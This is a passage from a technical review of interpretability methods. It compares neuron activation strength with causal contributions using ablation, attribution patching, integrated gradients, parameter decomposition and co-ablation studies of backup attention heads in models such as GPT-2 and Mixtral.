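Fakhar and colleagues then studied the chaotic-series network that contains the nearly flat unit 32. It is an echo state network with 36 hidden units, and the connections between them are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the readout weights, which combine the units' activities into the output.

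Activity turned out to be a poor indicator of contribution, although the researchers had expected it to be a good, though imperfect, one. Over time, some units' activity rose and fell with their contribution, others' moved in the opposite direction, and others' showed no correlation. The units with the most positive, the most negative and no correlation had very similar activity, so nobody could have distinguished them using recordings alone.

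The readout weights explain part of this. Unit 22 had the largest weight, and its contribution varied a lot although its activity varied little. Unit 12 had the smallest weight, and its contribution varied little although its activity varied a lot. Fakhar and colleagues found the same relationship when they repeated the analysis with 50 different random seeds. Multiplying each unit's activity by its readout weight could therefore have corrected part of the difference between activity and contribution, without removing any units.

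The correction is incomplete because units also affect each other. A unit's direct effect on the network's output at any moment is its activity times its readout weight, and these products sum exactly to the output. The Shapley contributions add up to the same output but divide it differently, because removing a unit also changes what the other units do at later time steps. This indirect effect is the better argument for intervening, since it can't be calculated from the unit's activity and readout weight alone.

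However, activation strength is likely to be an unusually poor guide to contribution in an echo state network. Training never changes the hidden units, so it can't make the useful ones more active, and it can make up for a faint signal with a large readout weight. In most networks, training changes every layer, and the pruning studies found little sign of important faint activations in large language models. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the readout after each removal to keep the network stable. The contributions they report therefore measure what a unit adds to a network that can partly readjust, whereas an ordinary ablation allows no readjustment.

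They found a similar mismatch in a 100-unit network that generates waves of a requested frequency. They suspect the link between activity and contribution weakens with every layer a signal passes through, but they left this to future work.

### Measured contributions in larger networks

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, which shares several authors with that study, applied the same method to bigger networks, including a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest contributions reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, contributions were spread across more neurons, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%.

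The largest model tested was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight "experts", or blocks of neurons, and a router decides which ones process each token. The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, and one expert in the first layer stood out on all of them. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer caused no significant drop.

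The ranking also held on a harder task. After measuring each expert's contribution to simple arithmetic, the researchers removed experts while the model solved school mathematics problems, on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, more than a quarter of the total, lowered the score by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

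A few components matter far more than the rest, and measuring contributions can find them even in a model with tens of billions of parameters. But these experiments didn't compare the ranking by contribution with one based on activation. The router may send many tokens to the expert that stood out. If so, counting how often each expert was active might have identified it with much less compute.

### Activations and contributions in ResNet-50

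Melander and colleagues directly compared activity and contribution in the image classifier ResNet-50. For 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class. This method averages the output's sensitivity over a series of steps from a baseline input to the real image.

At every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the contributions became more concentrated in deeper layers. So on a typical image, many active channels contributed little to the network's answer. For instance, a channel that detects fur might respond to a rug in the background of a picture of a violin.

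Activation size also can't show whether a channel raises or lowers the score of the correct class. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative, but a channel's contribution can be, even when the channel is strongly active. In early layers, channels that raised the score a lot at some positions in the image also tended to lower it a lot at others. This link weakened in later layers.

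Melander and colleagues tested whether contributions or activations were better for choosing which channels to ablate. They trained separate sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild data from a few recurring patterns, on each measure. For each class, they found the pattern that followed the class most closely, ablated the channels most prominent in it, and measured accuracy on that class and on another chosen at random.

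Selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activation. Removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate the network's ability to recognise the target class, and keeping only the selected channels preserved that ability better. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes almost unaffected.

The overall effects were weaker in a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens, but the two measures differed more sharply in one respect. Activation patterns in its residual stream followed the classes more closely than contribution patterns did, yet in the deeper half of the model, removing the channels selected by activation hurt performance on other classes more than on the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carry information about a class while lowering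 its score, much as some inhibitory neurons in the brain respond to a visual feature and dampen the response to it.

The comparison favours contributions by construction, because contribution estimates include how sensitive the class score is to each channel, which activations can't contain. Melander and colleagues also looked for patterns only in the positive contributions, which excluded channels that lower the score, and they had no equivalent way to filter the activations. The results are good evidence that information about later layers helps identify the channels that matter. They are weaker evidence that one has to remove a component to learn its importance, because Melander and colleagues calculated every contribution from activations and gradients in the intact network and used ablation only to check the result.

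## The case for combining activation with downstream sensitivity

Melander and colleagues' method reflects a middle position in the dispute. On this view, researchers may be able to predict a component's importance by combining its activation strength with how strongly the output responds to it, without intervening on every component separately.

### Estimating a patch from its slope

The main tool for this is attribution patching. It uses the gradient ∂Y/∂a, the rate at which the output measure Y changes when a component's activation a changes slightly and all later components respond. Over a short enough distance, any smooth curve is nearly straight, so replacing a with a′ should change the output by roughly the distance times the slope:

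Y(x | do(A = a′)) − Y(x) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂Y/∂a

The left side is the total effect that exact patching measures, and the right side is the first term of its Taylor expansion. Zero ablation sets a′ to zero, so the size of the estimate becomes |a| × |∂Y/∂a|, or activation strength times sensitivity.

The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the component. In the earlier example with y = 10a + 0.1b + 2c and c = 0.4b, the gradient for b is 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9. Changing b from 5 to 0 gives an estimate of −4.5, which equals the true total effect. Errors come from the nonlinear parts of a network, such as activation functions, attention and normalisation.

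Attribution patching takes much less compute than exact patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, estimate the effects of all components on a pair of prompts with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. Exact patching of every neuron activation in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, would need 2.7 billion runs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

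Kramár and colleagues use the gradient estimates to decide which components to patch exactly, starting with the largest. Exact patching reveals components whose importance the gradient overestimates. Underestimates are more serious, because a component with a badly underestimated effect may be so far down the list that nobody checks it.

### Where the slope misleads

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a component feeds a sigmoid with z = 3, and patching replaces this value with 0. The output falls from 0.953 to 0.5, a change of 0.453. But the slope at z = 3 is only 0.0452, so attribution patching estimates a change of 3 × 0.0452 = 0.136, less than a third of the true effect.

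At z = 10 the error is far worse. The estimate is 0.0005 and the true change is 0.5, so a strongly active and important component would look irrelevant. The estimate can also be too large. If the patch instead raises z from 0 to 3, the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.75 for the same true change of 0.453.

Attention often creates this situation. A head uses softmax to turn its scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. If only one score varies, softmax is a sigmoid. When a head already gives one token nearly all its weight, a slight change in the scores barely affects the weights, but a patch from another prompt may shift the head's attention completely. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many badly underestimated effects among queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to calculate its scores.

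Estimates for connections between components can have the opposite error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. For one outlier, the paper traced how the output changed as the patch was applied gradually. The output changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

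### Averaging the slope

Integrated gradients, the method that Melander and colleagues used, replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the way:

effect = (a′ − a) × (average of ∂Y/∂a between a and a′)

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at z = 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.070, 0.149 and 0.235. Multiplying their average (about 0.151) by 3 gives 0.454, almost exactly the true change of 0.453. For any smooth curve, using enough steps brings the result as close as needed to the true change.

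However, finding the slope at z = 1.5 means setting the component to 1.5 and running the model again, which is itself an intervention. For a single component, three such runs take more computation than the one run that exact patching needs, so the method saves computation only if many components share the same runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common way to do this, which moves the whole input in small steps from one prompt to the other and adds up each component's gradients. This avoids relying on the gradient at a single point, where it might be near zero. But all the components now move together, so the result may no longer equal the effect of patching any one of them.

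### Cancellation and the AtP\* corrections

Kramár and colleagues handled flat attention curves differently in their improved method, AtP\*. For each patched query or key, they recalculate the softmax exactly and multiply the change in attention weights by the gradient from that point on. The linear approximation then starts after the softmax, which causes the flatness. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. On one set of prompts about cities, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

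Their second correction deals with cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1.0 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, it becomes −0.999, and the estimated total is 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

The remedy, GradDrop, recalculates the gradients once for each layer, treating that layer's output as fixed, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the layer that contains the component itself. In the example, fixing the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0. If the model has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through only one, the final estimate is about 0.11. This is close to the true value of 0.1 only because of the numbers chosen here, but the component would no longer rank near the bottom.

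Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the worst underestimates that GradDrop fixed among MLP neurons. Two of the three neurons they examined had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which implies heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer and may still miss some important components. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random groups of the unchecked components to put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be. Even a perfect estimate of a component's effect in the intact network would miss backup components, which matter only when another component has failed.

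### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The table shows some of these results, along with those for integrated gradients applied to each component separately.

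| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, greater than | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% |

In the indirect-object task, a model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it should produce a number larger than an earlier one. Errors were largest for factual recall, but the tasks also used different patches. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect-object prompts and inserted a random token in the others. The random tokens may have pushed activations further from their original values.

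On Pythia-410M's indirect-object prompts, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with about 40. This is puzzling, because more steps should bring the error towards zero. Something other than the curve's shape may therefore cause the gap between the estimates and the measurements here, and attribution patching's error on these prompts may not come entirely from using a single slope.

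Estimates can rank heads fairly accurately even when they are far off on the size of each effect. Across all attention heads, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) between estimated and measured effects was 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, despite the 51.7% error. On Pythia-410M it was only 0.35. For indirect objects in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest. The one it missed, head 11 in layer 4, detects repeated tokens. This head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimate, because attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

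Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the response of the whole downstream network. In three model families, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the activation function next to the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for local curvature alone made the estimates worse. AtP\* succeeds by fixing a local step, but it recalculates the softmax for queries and keys, whereas Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and MLP neurons.

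They also offer a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂Y/∂a + ½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²Y/∂a²

On the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, this correction cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In the sigmoid example, it gives 0.136 + 0.184 = 0.320, which is closer to 0.453 but still too small. But it needs two backward passes for every head, which is at least as much computation as patching the head exactly, so it is more useful for explaining errors than for saving computation.

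### Using a few exact measurements

If the errors follow a pattern, measuring some of them exactly might help correct the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. On a single prompt, many components also had errors in the same direction.

Their method, Guided-AP, uses part of a fixed budget to measure a representative sample of components. It shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by the sample's median error and uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, they measured 256 neurons per layer out of as many as 14,336. Across three tasks, the remaining errors totaled 0.7% to 1.2% of the total size of the effects. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than if they had used the same computing time only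 to check the largest estimates.

Without this shift, how much checking attribution patching needed depended heavily on the task. To bring the total error down to 1%, Zhang and colleagues had to measure 32 neurons per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual recall. Activation and sensitivity together were therefore nearly enough to estimate the neurons' effects on subject-verb agreement, but not on factual recall.

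A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. Correcting average effects on new prompts with errors measured on earlier ones reduced the error for factual recall by 75% to 79% in two models. But in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error for indirect objects by 52%, so a correction that works on one task may not work on another.

Results also vary across other models and components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089). When directions in the instructions were altered, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but exact patching found a negative effect. *RelP* (2025), which replaces gradients with coefficients from different propagation rules, came closer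 to exact patching than ordinary attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

### Which method finds the better circuit

An accurate score for each component doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because a circuit's components have to work together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test the circuits themselves. Each method scores the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and patches the rest with values from a contrasting prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

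f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the contrasting prompt's answer, and "empty" means that every connection is patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark repeats this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of connections to all of them, and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1. Lower scores are better.

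| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Information flow routes is the closest method here to reading activations alone. It uses no gradients or interventions, and keeps a connection if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input. It usually beat choosing connections at random but did much worse than attribution patching. This result supports combining activation with downstream sensitivity.

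Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. A more basic problem is that exact patching measures each connection with all the others intact, and these separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are patched together. But attribution patching has the same limitation, so this limitation alone can't explain why exact patching did worse.

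Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit so they could check each method's results against it. They measured how reliably each method scored true circuit connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better version of integrated gradients reached 0.81, attribution patching 0.73, information flow routes 0.71, and exact patching only 0.28. On this one small model, adding gradients to activations helped little unless the gradients were averaged, as in integrated gradients.

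Later entrants have built on these methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, led the benchmark's public ranking. But good benchmark results don't always carry over to other behaviours. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close parentheses, tried attribution patching on connections, but the resulting circuits didn't reproduce the models' behaviour well enough, so it went back to exact patching.

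### A parallel in control theory

Control engineers face a similar problem when they simplify a model of a machine or an industrial process by dropping the internal variables, called states, that matter least. For linear systems, they have a measure that combines how strongly inputs drive a state with how strongly that state affects the outputs.

Consider a single state x with input u and output y:

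x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·u(t)  and  y(t) = c·x(t)

The state loses half its value at every step. If the input is random noise with a variance of 1, the state's variance is

P = b² + (0.5b)² + (0.25b)² + … = b²/0.75

If the state starts at 1 and receives no further input, the sum of its squared outputs is Q = c²/0.75. The Hankel singular value combines the two:

√(P × Q) = |b × c|/0.75

It is the largest ratio of the size of the later output to the size of the past input that produced it. We can compare two independent states, each with its own input and output.

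| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gain, b | 10 | 0.1 |
| Output gain, c | 0.01 | 10 |
| Typical activity, √P | 11.5 | 0.115 |
| Effect on later output, √Q | 0.0115 | 11.5 |
| Hankel singular value | 0.133 | 1.33 |

State 1 is 100 times as active as state 2 but has a tenth of the importance, so an engineer who kept the more active state would keep the wrong one. When a state is dropped by the standard method, the error is at most twice that state's Hankel singular value times the size of the input. For state 1, this limit is 0.267 times the size of the input.

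Neither the Hankel singular value nor activation times gradient depends on the units used to measure a state, so both avoid the problem of arbitrary scale that affects activation strength.

The parallel has two limits. When states influence each other, the Hankel singular values generally belong to combinations of states rather than individual states. In a linear system, the output's sensitivity to a state also doesn't depend on the input, while in a neural network it can change with every prompt.

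### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied how this sensitivity varies between prompts. They asked how much a push along some direction in a language model's activations raises the probability of tokens that express a concept. For refusal, for instance, these tokens would include "cannot" and "won't". To a first approximation,

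change in the concept's probability ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here v is the push, and J is a table of gradients that converts v into changes in the logits. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. SD and corr are the standard deviation and correlation across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, typically about 1% of those available. A component could therefore write a large vector into the residual stream and barely affect the output, if the vector pointed outside those directions. Capacity also predicted the size of the output change well when the researchers pushed activations in random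 directions at a wide range of strengths.

Responsiveness, the second factor, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, then SD(r) = √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.01 when q is 0.01%. As long as the text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of any increase in probability. So the same push can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another.

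The third factor, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, pushing along a concept's direction could make the concept less likely.

These results explain why a direction that reliably detects a concept may do little to produce it. Shafran and Geva tested this explanation by training linear probes only on directions with high capacity. Across the models, these probes were 17% to 118% better at steering the output and only 3% worse at detecting concepts.

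Activation strength enters this formula only through the length of v. If v is the change that a patch makes, a stronger component may produce a longer v, but the direction of v and the current prompt determine how much that length matters. Because the sensitive directions vary with context, one would have to calculate sensitivity separately for each prompt, as attribution patching does.

### Training a network to predict importance

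Another option is to learn the relationship between activation and importance from many interventions and use it to predict importance on new inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) took this approach in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). An earlier method of theirs relied on gradients, which they considered an often poor approximation to causal importance.

SPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which responds to a single direction in the incoming activations and writes to a single direction in the matrix's output. A subcomponent's "inner activation" is a number, h, that measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction it responds to. Each subcomponent has its own very small network, which converts h into a predicted importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent on that input should not change the model's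 output.

SPD uses random ablations to train these small networks. At each training step, it multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between that subcomponent's g and 1. One penalty discourages changes to the model's output, and another discourages high values of g. Lowering g therefore avoids the first penalty only where removing the subcomponent doesn't change the output.

SPD gives each subcomponent its own small network, so one might count as important when h exceeds 0.01 and another only when h exceeds 5. It therefore doesn't assume that strong subcomponents matter more than weak ones, but it does assume that h alone is enough to predict a subcomponent's importance on any input. Predicting importance this way worked in toy models whose mechanisms were already known. Bushnaq and colleagues warned that other models would probably need a more flexible predictor, perhaps one that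 used the inner activations of all subcomponents.

Its successor, VPD, has a much larger predictor. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used VPD to split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which remained in use after training. The predictor is an eight-layer transformer that receives, for every token, the 27,648 activations entering the 24 weight matrices that VPD splits. Its attention runs in both directions, so a prediction for one token can draw on the tokens before and after it.

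The predictor therefore has information about the layers after a subcomponent as well as those before it. VPD first rescales the input to each matrix to a standard size, so the predictor receives the relative sizes of the activations within each input but not their overall size. The published dimensions imply that the predictor has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it analyses.

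The team tried several other designs before this one, and describes its smaller changes to SPD simply as helpful for language models. It most likely introduced the new predictor to address the limitation that the SPD paper had pointed out. Bushnaq and colleagues also explain that a subcomponent's own activation can mislead, because the subcomponent may respond strongly to the activations at its layer, only for later parts of the model to suppress its effect. A predictor that uses only h can't tell whether the effect survives, but one with access to every layer might.

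VPD's predictions are useful but far from complete. The predictor assigned any importance to an average of only 205 subcomponents per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept just those, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. They describe their predictor as relatively simple for the task and expect better designs to improve on it.

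Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful ways to remove subcomponents that the predictor had rated as unimportant. The KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original models was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of this damage may come from many tiny effects adding up when they would normally cancel out, and the researchers don't think a good predictor has to withstand every such search. But the result means that low ratings for individual subcomponents don't guarantee that every combination of those subcomponents is safe to remove.

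## The case that importance depends on which other parts are working

Removing several parts of a network together can do serious harm even when removing any one of them seems harmless, as Bushnaq and colleagues found when they searched for harmful combinations of subcomponents. For example, suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, y = max(p, q). If p = q = 1, removing either signal leaves y at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Single ablation therefore misses both components. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.5, but only because it also counts the effect of removing one when the other is already missing.

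More precise estimates from the intact network don't help. If q drops to 0.9, the output depends only on p, so the gradient for q is zero and removing q still changes nothing. Removing p lowers the output by 0.1. Attribution patching estimates this effect as 1, which is ten times too large, while integrated gradients correctly gives 0.1. But 0.1 is the effect of removing p while q is available, and it can't be used to infer the effect when q is unavailable. Activation does show that both signals are strong, but it would show the same for a third component with an activation of 0.9 and no connection to the output.

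On this view, the effect of removing a component depends on which other components are still working, so measurements of the intact network, including single ablations, cannot determine that effect.

The network gives the same answer without q, so q seems unimportant if the question is what produces the output on ordinary inputs. But q matters to someone who wants to delete a behaviour by removing the parts responsible, or to know how much pruning a network will tolerate.

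### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-studied real case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it solves the indirect-object task. On the prompt about Mary and John, three late heads, which the team called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. When the team removed all three, the model still preferred "Mary", and eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more to that answer than before.

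They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that zeroes random activations and so could teach a network to keep backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. In their examples, replacing the output of one attention layer with values from other prompts made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

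In a second response, some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues describe the difference with a toy model in which a later component f responds to an earlier signal x. In self-repair, f is zero while x is intact and supplies a replacement once x is gone. In erasure, f equals −x, so it cancels x when x is present and has nothing to cancel when x is gone. In both cases, removing x barely changes the output.

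Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of self-repair in 2024. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the study traced self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

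### Measuring each head twice

If a backup matters only when something else is missing, the obvious remedy is to measure it with that something missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. The researcher first names a primary set S, such as the three name movers. Each remaining head u is then ablated twice, once with S in place and once with S removed, and its score is the growth in its effect:

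growth(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

E measures the size of a change in the model's logits:

E(v) = p₁(v₁ − v̄)² + p₂(v₂ − v̄)² + … (over all tokens)

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so it correctly scores zero. Changes to tokens with very low pᵢ count for little. The score is averaged over prompts and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

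In the max(p, q) example, if S contains only p, the effect of q grows from 0 to 1. The effect of an unconnected component stays at 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact network can miss this distinction completely. Their construction amounts to a network with the output

y = s + (1 − s) × b

where s is the signal from the primary set and b is the activation of a backup. A third component, n, isn't connected to the output. In the intact network s, b and n all equal 1, so b and n have the same activation. The gradient for b is 1 − s, which is 0, the same as for n, and removing either one changes nothing. Any score calculated from a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value. Once S is gone, s = 0 and y = b, so b carries the entire output and n still does nothing.

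This shows that a perfectly dormant backup is possible, not that real networks contain any. It also applies only to scores that treat each component separately. A researcher who compares components with each other, or looks at their weights, has more information.

A second result explains what the growth consists of. Write δ for the change in output that an ablation causes. The interaction between u and one member A of the primary set is whatever their joint ablation does beyond the sum of their separate effects:

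I(u, A) = δ(u and A) − δ(u) − δ(A)

For max(p, q) at p = q = 1, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole output lies in the interaction. If S contains two components, A and B, then

δ(u, with A and B removed) − δ(u) = I(u, A) + I(u, B) + I(u, A, B)

where the last term is what remains after accounting for the pairs. With three name movers there are seven such terms for each head, and ablating the head once more with S removed gives their sum. The formula is an identity that holds for any network, so it can't be evidence for backups. It does show why the method is cheap. It needed 283 ablation runs for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 567 for measuring every pair of a candidate and a name mover, which would still leave out the higher terms.

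The score compares only the sizes of the two effects, so if removing S reversed the direction of a head's effect without changing its size, the growth would be zero.

### What happens when the name movers go

In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57 on average. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52 of this margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The table shows the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured before and after the removal.

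| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The contribution of the documented backup heads rose by 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, as their net effect changed from negative to positive for the right answer. About half of the compensation among the heads therefore came from outside the documented backups.

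Removing only the eight backups lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing them along with the name movers lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the losses from removing each group separately. The real circuit behaves like a softened version of max(p, q). Its backups contribute even in the intact model, and half of the margin remains when all eleven heads are removed.

Gong and colleagues then tested which scores could distinguish the eight backups from the other heads. The AUC in the table is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

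| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP\* estimate | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. Ablating heads only after the removal also identifies heads that already mattered in the intact network, and subtracting each head's intact effect excludes them. Exact ablation and gradient estimates gave nearly the same results, so gradients work well here if they are calculated in both states.

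The backups' growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the harm they did to the task, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the model. With each of these as the primary set instead of the name movers, the AUC for the backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

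The test favours co-ablation in one way, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five backups without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. On this list, co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

### Signs of the backups in the intact model

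Some measurements of the intact network can help identify the backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking needs no ablation and reached an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by how much attention they pay to the right name reached 0.96. The proof doesn't apply to either score, because the first compares components with each other and the second uses knowledge of the task.

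Part of this success comes from depth. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that ranks late heads highly will do well. Among heads in those layers alone, the correlation score fell to 0.776 and the attention score to 0.788, while co-ablation stayed at 0.909. Activations still carry a good deal of information about which heads could stand in for which, but that information is in how heads vary together rather than in how strongly each one activates. Using it also requires identifying the name movers by some other method.

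To measure how much the backups do, rather than just identify them, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held a chosen group of heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads by co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But holding the top eight by correlation lowered it by 1.97, and holding the top eight by AtP\*, which included none of the documented backups, lowered it by 1.36.

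These larger losses make sense because some of the heads involved oppose the right answer. Holding such a head at its intact output keeps its opposition at full strength. A further ranking, by change in direct contribution, gave a loss of 1.62 and repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the score of the name the model is about to produce. Much of the repair in GPT-2 small may therefore come from opposing heads weakening rather than from backup components taking over.

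Evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, all in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried was positive 11 times but averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tried eight larger or differently built models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the four heads most involved in continuing the repetition, plus ten others chosen by the method being tested. Averaged over model families, removing the ten heads chosen by co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing ten random ones. The figure was 6.9 for AtP\* on the intact model and 4.2 for single ablation. Conditioning on the missing heads gave no clear advantage here over a good gradient estimate.

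The method also can't replace the search for the primary set. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a model with thousands of heads has millions of pairs, before counting larger groups. Researchers who account for the dependence on other parts still need something faster than testing every combination to decide which parts to remove first.

### Compensation as a fixed coupling

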